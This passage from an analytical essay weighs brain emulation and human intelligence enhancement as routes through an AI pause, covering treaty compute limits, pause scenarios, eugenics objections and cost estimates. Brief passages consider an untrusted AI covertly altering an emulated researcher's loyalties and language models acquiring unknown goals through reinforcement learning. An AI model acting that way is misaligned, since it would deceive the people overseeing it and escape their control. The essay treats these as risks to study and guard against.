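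Emulation's legal position would not be secure, however. Scher and colleagues say in their notes on the article covering research that the coalition might later restrict other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples include "connectomics, brain-inspired AI", and emulation depends on connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen the restrictions immediately for up to thirty days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree to keep them.

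If officials classed the work as "controlled", scientists could continue under monitoring. If they classed it as "prohibited", nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish it. The power to restrict research would help address the worry about half-understood data formats, but it could also stop an emulation project shortly before it succeeded.

The book's website has a stricter version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, meant only as an illustration. Its Article VIII automatically restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". The clause would cover emulation if officials counted it as AI.

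A finished emulation would probably count as AI under MIRI's draft, which defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the world. An emulated person would do all of these. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad, but their concern is that it covers things like spellcheckers.

The training limits would cause trouble before anyone finished an emulation. The draft counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method as training. Mineault equated a million hours of neural recordings with about a trillion tokens. Training a neural network usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a network of P parameters would need

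6 × P × 10¹² operations

This passes the 10²⁴ limit when P is about 170 billion. A low-fidelity emulation of that size might just be legal if inspectors approved it. One with a parameter for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses would reach 600 times the limit.

Even running the emulation could break the rules. By the lowest estimate in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, one emulated person needs about 10,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. An emulation changes its own parameters when it forms memories. If inspectors counted that as training, and included every operation, the emulation would reach the legal limit on its second day. An emulation that couldn't learn would avoid this problem but would be poor at alignment research.

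The technical body could solve this by granting an exemption, since it may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. But an emulation project would need that exemption, and would depend on the continued goodwill of both Washington and Beijing. Gene editing needs no exemption, because it produces people instead of programs. The draft also leaves room for narrow AI that helps biologists, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope will speed up augmentation. Whether or not MIRI intended it, the agreement suits the book's preferred route much better than the route in the 2024 footnotes.

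### How far governments had come by late 2026

By late 2026 no government had adopted this agreement or anything close to it. Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that the political will did not exist. In its *Summary* (2026), published in May, MIRI replied that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public support suddenly creates it. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Later they would tell each other about large training runs, and only then negotiate limits that each could verify. The promise would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, though that is still very far from a ban on training. Delay also makes enforcement harder.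 The draft mainly controls the training of new models because it assumes that existing ones can't do much to advance AI research. That was a judgement about the models of August 2025, and it is no longer safe. Inspectors might now have to monitor how people use existing models as well.

### Would smarter people build AI sooner?

The obvious objection to augmentation is that some of the people it makes smarter would work on AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, argues that amplification would still reduce the risk of extinction on balance. He gives only the arguments for this view in the post, leaving the reasons amplification might increase the risk for possible later parts.

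One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments is a "reversal test", a method from Bostrom's work on enhancement. He considers whether, if making people smarter would increase the risk, making them less smart would reduce it. He thinks it would not, and finds it implausible that today's level happens to be the safest, so he concludes that more intelligence would probably help. But if Wei Dai was right in 2011 that the risk of an accidental disaster rises with intelligence before it falls, making people slightly less intelligent might reduce the risk.

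Benson-Tilsen's argument about difficulty is stronger. He thinks building an AI that kills everyone takes much less understanding than building one that helps, just as cutting someone open takes less knowledge than performing surgery that helps them. Careless developers can also learn from many failed attempts, whereas those who want a safe superintelligence have to get it right the first time. Extra brainpower should therefore help the careful side more. This seems plausible for the problem as a whole, but it doesn't establish which side would finish first.

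He also expects smarter people to be less willing to build dangerous AI. They would see the danger more vividly, much as someone who understands viruses is more wary of a used needle. AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings that their work was lethal if the warnings came from many people who were clearly smarter than they are. A richer society with millions of geniuses curing diseases would also have less reason to gamble on AI. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that very smart people can still deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete.

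Under a halt, the risk from having more geniuses depends on how many would break the law rather than how many would join AI companies. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They also warn that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI without attracting attention. Suppose 10,000 people are capable of this and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying it in secret. The chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. If augmentation raised the number of capable people to 100,000, at least one attempt would be almost certain. To keep the risk where it was, each person would have to be ten times less likely to try. Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests that smarter people would be less likely to try, but he doesn't claim to know by how much.

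### The charge of eugenics

*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an article in the online magazine Truthdig, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their real aims. It says they want superintelligence as soon as it is safe, and hope it will bring a future that includes uploaded minds and "posthuman" successors. The article agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but favors a permanent ban, arguing that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control for long.

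The eugenics charge mainly concerns those successors. The author distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no descendants of any kind. The author argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction. As evidence, the author cites Yudkowsky's remark that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. In another conversation, Yudkowsky said that having an ordinary child once "transhuman" children were possible would be like deliberately having a "crippled" one. The author calls the replacement of humans by supposedly superior digital beings "digital eugenics".

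The quotations are damaging, but the claim of concealment is overstated. In the book's public supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmented researchers should work out how to build a superintelligence. They also consider a delay of eighty years, which is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that they want superintelligence as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky qualified his remark about sacrificing humanity by saying that people don't face that choice.

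The augmentation plan faces a more familiar form of the charge, that it would breed some people to be better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares don't answer this directly. They acknowledge ethical problems with creating "genetically engineered supergeniuses" and say that people must weigh them against the danger of extinction. They add that modest enhancement would be good for humanity even without AI. Benson-Tilsen gives a better answer in a different context. He argues that a technology available only to a few might let them escape society's control, while a widely available one would strengthen the majority's ability to restrain the few. A defender could also point out that twentieth-century eugenics programmes sterilised people by force, whereas parents could choose enhancement freely.

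These answers work for a service that any family can use. They work less well for a government programme to produce a small team of researchers, because its children would be conceived for a job they never agreed to do. Wide access would avoid this, since alignment researchers could come from whichever enhanced children grew up wanting the work, but the programme would have to be far larger. Emulation also avoids the problem, because the person scanned is an adult who can refuse. The Truthdig article would still oppose it, because its aim is to prevent minds from living in computers.

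## Long pauses, short pauses and AI-assisted emulation: proposals since 2023

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a halt of eighty years while people become clever enough to solve alignment. Other writers since 2023 have looked for a shorter pause, often by having AI help build emulations. But an AI able to build an emulation may be the kind of system that a halt would forbid.

### Growing a brain instead of scanning one

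*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong post written when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model, considers both a long pause and a short one. It proposes simulating the growth of a human nervous system from the embryo instead of scanning a brain, which in Dalrymple's plan needed hundreds of thousands of microscopes. The author claims no expertise and calls the idea very speculative.

The author starts so early because emulated people must be able to learn, and Dalrymple doubted that his own emulations could. Simulated neurons would have to form and prune connections as real ones do in adulthood. The author reasons that simulating development from the beginning may not be much harder than simulating that. This seems optimistic, since cells in an embryo also divide, migrate and send out axons over long distances, and adult neurons do very little of that.

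Modellers would begin with simulations of chemistry and use them to build models of proteins, then organelles (the working parts inside a cell), then whole cells, and finally a nervous system. At each level they would run a detailed simulation of the level below, adjust it until it matched experiments, and train a model to reproduce its results with less computation. As evidence that AI can find such shortcuts, the author cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and an AI simulation of potassium atoms that correctly predicted a new state of matter.

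Working upward should also require less data. Fitting a model directly to recordings of a million receptors may require estimating a million separate numbers, whereas a simulation can use the same few numbers for every receptor of one type. The differences between synapses, which Dalrymple wanted to scan, would have to emerge as the simulated brain grew.

The author guesses that the computations that matter in a neuron are fewer than those in a cheap computer. If a cheap computer does 10¹⁰ operations a second, 86 billion of them, one for each neuron in the brain, would do about 10²¹, roughly as many as a million H100 chips. If the guess is right, this is an upper limit on what an emulation needs. It is 100,000 times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a brain model that tracks proteins and gene expression, so the learned shortcuts would have to be extremely good to keep an emulation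 within it.

The project would start with roundworms and move gradually to larger animals, partly to check the method and partly to avoid creating minds that suffer in unnatural ways. A worm is a good first test because it grows from egg to adult in about three days and nearly always ends up with the same neurons. Human simulations are much harder to check. Researchers can image a few cubic millimetres of fetal brain finely enough to see its connections, and they would match the embryo simulation to such data before going further. But no two human brains have the same wiring, so a simulated brain could differ from every real one without being wrong, and modellers would have to decide which differences matter.

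The finished mind would not be a copy of anyone, so strictly speaking it would not be an emulation. Its developers could not choose a person with a long record of decency to copy, or test the result against that person's memories. The project would in effect be raising a child, who at ordinary speed would need about twenty-five years to become a researcher. At ten times that speed the child would need two and a half years, but biological parents and teachers would be far too slow to bring it up. Language models could keep pace, but a person they raised might not have the ordinary human values that were the reason for the project. The proposal does not discuss upbringing.

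According to the author, this work could finish before an ordinary effort to build superintelligence only if governments paused that effort. The pause would need to be long, though the author gives no figure. A short pause could be enough if human-level AI did the engineering, thinking many times faster than people, but the author calls this possibility "a far shot".

### Which AI the pause would allow

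A commenter pointed out that a general pause on AI would also stop the successors to AlphaFold, which the plan depends on. The author replied that the pause should cover only general-purpose language models above some level of ability, such as o1 or o3. That would work for the long pause, because development of specialised models of proteins and cells could continue, but not for the short one, which needs AI that can replace human engineers and is therefore well above o3. Governments would have to let companies develop general AI up to the human level, stop them there, and then use it, so the short pause would start later, after the world had taken more of the risk.

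The commenter also thought biological simulation should focus on medicine for now. Designing targeted cancer vaccines, for example, is harder than anything AlphaFold can do but easier than simulating an organ, and investors will fund it. The author agreed that companies should do this, and had already suggested that good models of neurons might attract more money for research on neurological disease than for emulation.

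They disagreed more about safety. The commenter raised the old worry that such minds could copy and alter themselves until they were no longer much like humans. The author proposed that the simulated people should at first make no changes to themselves and work as alignment researchers, with many fast copies made of the best ones. Later they could make one volunteer slightly smarter while the others monitored her. She would describe her ideal world in detail, perhaps under "a lie detector which actually works", though much would depend on this device and nobody had one.

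The author admitted that the group could still go wrong at some stage, but thought language models were riskier. The models resemble people only because they learned to predict human writing, and developers then use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems in mathematics and programming. The author argued that the more of this training they receive, the less their thinking has to resemble a human's, and that nobody can tell what goals they will end up with.

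The commenter compared the rule against self-modification to old proposals to keep AI in a sealed box, which companies dropped once connecting AI to the internet became profitable. The author conceded that simulated humans would face the same commercial pressure, and claimed only that they would be safer under it than language models would be. That reply is reasonable, but it makes enforcing the pause more important, because the second stage is safe only if nobody is rushing.

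Finally, the commenter argued that people who routinely create and kill copies of themselves would probably come to value life differently. The author had not thought of this, and suggested storing unwanted copies for later revival, since storage is much cheaper than computing.

### Emulation just after early general AI

In 2023 Carl Shulman suggested a similar role for AI in a comment on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*. The post argued that humans must become superintelligent themselves before they lose control, mainly through brain-computer interfaces. Its guess was that this would take about 15 years and that people had about six years of control left, three or four until general AI and two or three after it. Upgrading in time would therefore require about nine more years.

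Shulman thought that enhancement would let humans keep up with general AI for only weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same. Its value would have to come from better early decisions, such as how to align the first general AI. He doubted that interfaces would bring large gains in adults, since much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. But he thought the devices could have an unusual use in letting American and Chinese leaders verify that the other side was telling the truth about an AI treaty.

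Shulman acknowledged the usual risk of neuromorphic AI, but called emulation "relatively promising as a thing to try to do with early AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Advanced AI could develop emulation quickly, and people could then copy the emulations, speed them up and gradually enhance them into enormous minds of human origin.

In this order, general AI comes first, emulation second and superintelligence last. That largely removes Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI, because a discovery about the cortex matters less once developers already have general AI. It also shortens the pause, which would only need to last from the first general AI until the emulations were ready. But the world would have to pause AI development just when AI had become most useful and each company could see that the next step was close.

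AI-assisted emulation would also require trusting the AI. Shulman himself warned against giving an untrusted AI read and write access to human brains, and an AI that writes an emulated brain's software has something close to that. Engineers could limit the danger by emulating animals first and by testing each component against recordings from living tissue that were withheld from the AI. Such tests would catch ordinary mistakes more reliably than they would catch a deliberate change to an emulated person's loyalties.

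Other commenters on the post thought a few years was far too short. A former neuroscience student who had moved into AI safety wanted a delay of about 20 years, starting sooner than the post's six years, and thought extra effort would do more to lengthen the delay than to speed up the research. Another put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, and could imagine one in 30 years only after radical breakthroughs, mostly in worlds where people had already built superintelligence and survived it.

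### Enhanced human labour

Anyone with an AI good enough to build emulations could ask it to work on alignment instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered when people should prefer "enhanced human labor", his term for emulated or otherwise enhanced humans. He mainly compares this with an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that does alignment research better than the best humans and that people can trust to do it. Building one probably requires some success at giving an AI human-like values. If that fails, people could decide never to build superintelligence or could enhance human researchers, who might have human-like values by default.

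Carlsmith adds a caveat that greatly limits the argument. Someone who thinks that even a trustworthy AI doing the research could not solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better. Emulation helps if the obstacle is trust, because people have more reason to rely on the values of emulated researchers. But if the problem is too hard for minds slightly better than the best humans, emulated researchers will also fail unless somebody enhances them much further.

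A pause would have to last long enough to develop the enhancement and then for the enhanced researchers to finish their work. Carlsmith treats restraint on AI capabilities as a separate requirement from progress on safety. AI could shorten the first period if people trusted it with neuroscience but not with alignment. That position is coherent because people can check a model of a neuron against a real neuron, but they have no safe superintelligence to compare a proposed design with.

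One reader objected that Carlsmith had left out a future in which humans carefully keep becoming more capable, perhaps forever. Carlsmith replied that he had meant never building superintelligent AI, and agreed that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without such AI. In that case, emulation would not be a step toward aligned AI, and the ban on de novo AI would never need to end.

### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

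In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that would create the sort of period Shulman had in mind. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their deal begins with a temporary shutdown, after which companies resume building larger models in January 2030, slowly and under inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who previously worked at OpenAI, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

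Neither the project's announcement nor the Axios report mentions emulation or human augmentation. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of further research that the project published the next day, mentions both, but in connection with Plan S, a different proposal that the project does not recommend. Plan S would halt progress at the frontier indefinitely, for at least a few years. Possible conditions for ending the halt include "alignment progress, lie detectors, human uploads, or intelligence enhancement".

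In the LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader asked why its account of Plan S left out human enhancement. A co-author replied that the alternative plans were only sketches, that enhancement would put many readers off, and that it seemed less important than others thought. The co-author suggested that better public reasoning or widespread lie detectors might prepare the world for superintelligence just as well. Enhancement could also backfire, the co-author added, if genetically enhanced children built superintelligence faster, or if a million people with unsafe brain implants became slightly insane and tried to build it at home.

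The reader thought that higher intelligence mattered far more than the other measures, arguing that nobody would be having the conversation if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent. The author answered that such a large increase across the whole population would be very unlikely even after 60 years of a successful ban, and that many people at the leading AI companies are already highly intelligent. This is a fair objection to enhancing everyone, but it has little bearing on a small group of emulated researchers working inside an institution.

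The reader had suggested something similar. In that proposal, people would never build de novo superintelligence. They could instead emulate a few wise individuals at high speed and trust them to turn themselves into something that would prevent such a superintelligence, while everyone else waited for the technology to become widely available. This would require more of the first emulations than alignment research does, because they would have to hold power over the whole world. Another participant thought emulation much riskier than most other kinds of enhancement.

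Someone else complained that the scenario includes about ten years of powerful AI but ignores companies working on brain mapping and emulation. A member of the team accepted the general point and said they had probably missed some important technologies. The gap is significant because another reply from the team describes a long period in which many people have access to roughly human-level AI, which is when Shulman thought emulation would be worth attempting.

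Whether ten years would be enough depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Sandberg's median date of 2064 is 34 years after the scenario's companies start scaling again. If AI makes some of the research ten times faster and the share f goes at its old pace, the project takes

34 × (f + (1 − f)/10) years

To finish by 2040, f can be at most about 22 per cent, and growing tissue, recording from animals and building microscopes could easily take up more than that. With thirty years instead of ten, f could be as high as 87 per cent, so even a modest contribution from AI would be enough. An authority running the slowdown could keep AI at the human level for longer, but the 2040 plan was not designed to wait for emulation.

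Soares called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, though he still prefers Plan S. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers, according to a quotation in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by the blogger thezvi. He hopes the slower plan would at least produce evidence that persuaded leaders to stop. The project did not choose Plan S because it thought such an agreement would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

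A LessWrong participant proposed making the halt more stable by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with many existing chips. Rebuilding the supply chain might take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart as soon as a treaty was broken. The participant was content to wait a century for the world to become more peaceful. Such a halt would hinder emulation much more than genetic enhancement, because emulated people would need many advanced chips to run. One of the scenario's authors thought the proposal might be as good as the 2040 plan, but worried that a secret project with hidden chips would have a larger advantage if nobody else had any.

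### Buterin's road to uploading

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 that somebody would eventually build superintelligence despite a ban, unless a world government could detect and stop every small group working on its own GPUs. He thought humans using tools with their hands could not compete with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, so he wanted people and computers to work together much more closely.

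Brain-computer interfaces would come first, cutting the time for exchanges between people and machines from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain would follow, and eventually people might upload their minds. Buterin also saw uploading as the ultimate physical defence, because people could make backups of themselves. Backups do protect against bombs and viruses, but thieves could steal them.

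Shulman's comment from the same year is a good objection to Buterin's first step, a faster connection between brain and computer. Shulman thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, which a faster connection would not increase. Uploading could increase it if the emulations ran fast enough, but it is Buterin's last step and he set no date for it. Without a halt to AI development, people would have to achieve uploading before AI got too far ahead of them.

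In 2025 Buterin suggested that governments could prepare to slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. He wanted this to give humanity time to prepare. He did not propose it as a way to finish developing uploading, and it would be too short for that. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Two years of such a cut would allow about four months' worth of progress and so delay AI by about 20 months. A deeper cut over the same period could delay it by at most two years. A delay of this length might be enough to test a dangerous model properly or negotiate a longer halt.

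### Storing brains during a long delay

Most of these proposals would take decades unless AI did much of the work, so they face Bostrom's objection that people will die waiting for the medicine superintelligence might bring. About 170,000 people die each day, or over 60 million a year. A researcher in brain preservation suggested on LessWrong in 2026 that preserving the brains of people who die during the delay could make it easier to accept. Technicians would use chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain before it decayed, in the hope that somebody could revive the person later, possibly as an emulation.

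In the simplest case in Bostrom's 2026 paper, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with safe superintelligence. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below about 97 per cent.

Preservation adds something to the other side of the comparison. Let q be the chance that a person who dies during the wait is later revived into the same long life. Waiting is then worth 40 + 1,400q years, and building superintelligence at once is better only if

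p < 0.97 − q

The researcher and colleagues surveyed doctors, who typically estimated a 25 per cent chance that a well-preserved patient could ever be revived. Using that figure for q lowers the threshold substantially, to 72 per cent, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent would still go ahead. On these assumptions, q would have to be above 72 per cent to change that person's mind.

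The doctors' estimate could rise. In another survey, neuroscientists' median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories. Researchers working on the question expect somebody to decode a memory from a preserved brain within five years. But few people would benefit unless preservation became common. At current rates, at least 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year pause. If a tenth of them chose preservation and a quarter of those were revived, that would be 30 million people, or 2.5 per cent of the dead.

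The researcher wants more money for preservation and AI development slow enough to be safe, not a moratorium that lasts until emulation works. Still, the two plans fit together well. A preserved brain can be stored until microscopes improve, so a terminally ill alignment researcher could volunteer now even if no one scanned the brain for decades. Having people in storage would also give the living a reason to finish emulation, though the people in storage could not hold anyone to that promise.

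It is less clear that any of this would change what AI companies do. The researcher doubts that their leaders are hurrying mainly because they fear death, and thinks money and power are more likely motives. Preservation would mostly weaken the public argument that slowing down kills people, which could matter to a government deciding whether to impose a pause.

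## Two arguments against investing in emulation research

Two LessWrong posts from 2026 argue against funding emulation research as a way to reduce the risk from AI. One is the memo by the forum user djbinder, which estimated that running an emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. Djbinder thinks more funding for emulation would achieve almost nothing in time. The other post argues that more funding would produce only enough progress to help AI developers build something dangerous.

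### About a year after advanced AI

djbinder splits the work into scanning a brain and learning the rules by which its neurons compute and change. By the standards of earlier estimates, scanning looks cheap. It would take about 16,000 microscopes one year, at roughly $4 billion, whereas Dalrymple's plan needed 600,000 for ten years. The saving depends on engineers combining a very fast kind of light-sheet microscope with a way of preparing tissue that makes single synapses visible.

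The rules are harder to learn, because neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds but not how it changes over hours and days. An emulation has to reproduce those slower changes to be able to learn. To study them, a laboratory would grow neurons, stimulate them, kill them after a set time and measure their molecules, so each experiment would show their state at only one moment. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one of the brain's hundreds of types of neuron.

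Without advanced AI, human emulation would arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, according to djbinder. djbinder's memo relies partly on Schons, who guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could be built in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both guesses assume that somebody first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons allows that the human emulation could take a further 20 to 50 years. Even then, djbinder thinks the result would be a generic brain that cannot learn. djbinder also thinks that artificial general intelligence will probably arrive within five to ten years, and that emulation therefore has almost no chance of coming first.

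Emulation could follow soon after highly capable AI, as Shulman suggested in 2023. AI could take over the analysis and the design of experiments, but it couldn't speed up the growth of neurons, which take one to three months to mature. djbinder allows 3 to 12 months for learning the rules, 2 to 4 for testing the method on a mouse and 2 to 4 for scanning a human. The total could be as low as six months only if everything went right the first time, and it is more likely to be over a year. If so, a halt that began once AI had become that capable would need to last only a year or two, far less than most emulation proposals require.

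### What an emulated hour costs

An emulation needs most of its chips for memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing their current state, including what they need for learning, takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses would fill about 44,000 chips. djbinder's central estimate is 20,000, which assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses harmlessly. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

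The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. In the memo's most extreme comparison, a language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours and cost about a million times as much.

Even under a moratorium, emulations would cost far more than people for the same work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running at five times human speed costs $8,000 for each hour of thought, 40 times as much. Running without a break for a year, it would do the work of 22 people and cost about $350 million, enough to hire about 875 professionals. Emulated researchers would therefore have to be much better than the available humans, or at least much more trustworthy, which would be surprising because they would be copies of those same humans.

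Speed was supposed to be one of the advantages of emulations. In 2011, Salamon calculated that emulations running a thousand times faster than a brain could do 4,000 years of thinking during a four-year lead. djbinder thinks the limit on current hardware is about five times faster. The simulation has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. Simulating the neurons takes 11 of those, and passing signals between chips takes the rest. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to simulate the neurons. With a speed-up of five, a four-year lead would allow at most 20 years of thinking.

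These figures are for general-purpose chips. Given decades, engineers could design chips that store each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it, which I expect would bring large savings.

The cost of emulation also counts against an argument that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made in 2023. He suggested that emulated people could make a ban on de novo AI easier to maintain by doing the work that AI would otherwise do. But djbinder estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Emulations would have to become thousands of times cheaper before companies that wanted AI would accept them as a substitute.

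### Doubts about safety

If emulations are so expensive, the case for them has to rest on something only a human can supply. djbinder seriously considers two possibilities: that an emulation is a particular person, and that it has human values from the start.

Both arguments depend on the poorly understood rules for how neurons change. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thought tolerates errors. Learning and mood seem much more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and sedatives such as Valium make it harder to form memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly on its first day and then gradually become less like the original person, much as people can change when they take a drug for years. djbinder worries that uploading somebody might produce a person who is "effectively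 drunk or insane".

This objection is more specific than the worry about imperfect copies, and it also makes testing harder. Neither an interview on the first day nor a test of old memories would reveal the problem. Supervisors would have to watch the emulation for months or years of its own time, at $40,000 an hour, before relying on it.

djbinder also doubts that even a perfect copy would be easier to trust than an AI. Researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model, and developers will have spent far more effort on testing and training it. The first half of this seems weak to me, since an emulation is software too and its makers could record every simulated neuron. The second half is stronger in a world that keeps developing AI than in one that stopped decades ago.

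djbinder thinks enhancement would make matters worse, because its effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose design people control. Even a small dose of a drug can alter someone's personality, and making that person much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Another proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values, without asking it to do research. djbinder replies that researchers can already interview living people, which doesn't require anyone to die, and that language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

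### The estimate, factor by factor

djbinder then estimates what a $100 million investment made now would achieve. Without a moratorium, emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to matter, so nearly all the value lies in a scenario where governments halt AI at about the level of general intelligence, use it to develop emulation, and find that emulations greatly reduce the risk.

Most work done before advanced AI would be obsolete once it arrived, because the AI could redo it better. If advanced AI is ten years away, djbinder guesses that everything the field does before then will save two months of work afterwards. An extra $100 million would be about 15 per cent of the field's spending by then, so it would save about nine days. The estimate is the same if advanced AI is five years away, because the field would save less time but the $100 million would be a larger share of its spending.

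Those nine days matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during them. Let h be the chance of collapse in any month, T the number of months needed to finish an emulation and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the speed-up makes the difference is about

V = Δ × h × e^(−hT)

V is small if the halt is very stable, because there is no hurry, and also if it is very fragile, because it collapses long before anybody finishes. V is greatest when h = 1/T, meaning the halt lasts on average as long as the work. With Δ at 0.3 and T at 12 months, that maximum is 0.9 per cent. djbinder uses 0.3 per cent because the two lengths are unlikely to match so closely.

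The result is this multiplied by the chance that the scenario happens and by how much emulations would then help, expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last column repeats the calculation assuming that governments are certain to impose a moratorium.

| Factor | djbinder's figure | Moratorium certain to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 0.3% | 0.3% |
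| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a moratorium, if they are useful | 10% | 100% |
| Reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | 1,000 basis points |
| Result for $100 million | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 basis points |
| Result per $1 billion | 0.3 basis points | 3 basis points |

djbinder calls $100 million probably not worth spending at 0.3 basis points per billion, but thinks $10 million might be, because the first few million buy more and the figure rises to 1.5. By that standard, $100 million would be a reasonable investment for someone who was sure that a moratorium was coming.

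Emulation research would be a bad investment for someone sure that the moratorium would last. If h is zero, V and the whole product are also zero, because emulations will arrive eventually and getting them nine days sooner makes no difference. A halt with an even chance of lasting ten years gives an intermediate value of about 1.6 basis points per billion. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine a halt of eighty years. On this model, the more confident they are that it will hold, the less reason they have to pay for emulation early.

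Even so, on djbinder's own figures, having emulation at all under a stable halt would reduce risk by 10 per cent of 1,000 basis points, or one percentage point. That is over 300 times the reduction from spending $100 million, even with a moratorium certain to begin, because the calculation for that spending counts only the benefit of getting emulation nine days sooner.

The argument also assumes that AI does most of the research. Many proposals to combine a halt with emulation would stop AI earlier, leaving decades of research to human scientists and making early spending much more useful. Suppose emulation would take 30 years under such a halt, and spending $1 billion now would bring it forward by three. V is then at most about 4 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the $1 billion reduces risk by about 4 basis points, compared with 0.5 in djbinder's scenario where a moratorium is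 certain to begin. The three years are my guess, but I don't think they are too many, since djbinder estimates that $1 billion is 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending.

Even so, a guaranteed moratorium improves the estimate only tenfold, and being sure that emulations are useful would improve it another tenfold. Someone who rejects djbinder's doubts about cost and safety should therefore reach a very different answer, but someone who shares them shouldn't expect a treaty to make the plan worthwhile.

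None of these numbers is solid. djbinder calls the framework "deliberately very stylized", and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices supporting it. One commenter thought the memo was correct and important, and that emulation was a bad investment of time or money. The commenter mainly worried that almost nobody was reading the memo, and advised djbinder to explain at the top how much of the text an AI had written. djbinder added a note saying the ideas were human.

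### Why half an emulation might be worse than none

The other post dates from June 2026 or later, because it mentions the $500 million raised by the startup Flourish, which *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 4 June. The post's author is much more hopeful than djbinder about finished emulations, and thinks a true one would behave like a human over long periods, could make itself smarter, and might have a solid chance of ending the danger from AI. But the author thinks emulation research is harmful by default because of what comes before a finished emulation.

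Scientists must be able to make partial emulations before they can make a complete one. The post defines partial emulations broadly, as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, as would the tools for making one. Any project that gets far will produce results with some of that power, and AI developers will combine them with machine learning to build something more capable and less human. Solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of them would be bad, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range. Bostrom's warning about neuromorphic AI is an older version of this argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares raise it in a footnote about half-understood brain codes.

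The percentages are figures of speech, but the argument needs only a simple inequality. Let B be the amount by which a finished emulation would reduce risk, H the amount by which the partial results add to it, and q the chance of finishing. The partial results come out whether or not the project succeeds, so it is worth starting only if

q × B > H

If B is 10 percentage points and H is 2 percentage points, the project needs a better than one-in-five chance of finishing. Few people would give an emulation project starting today that high a chance.

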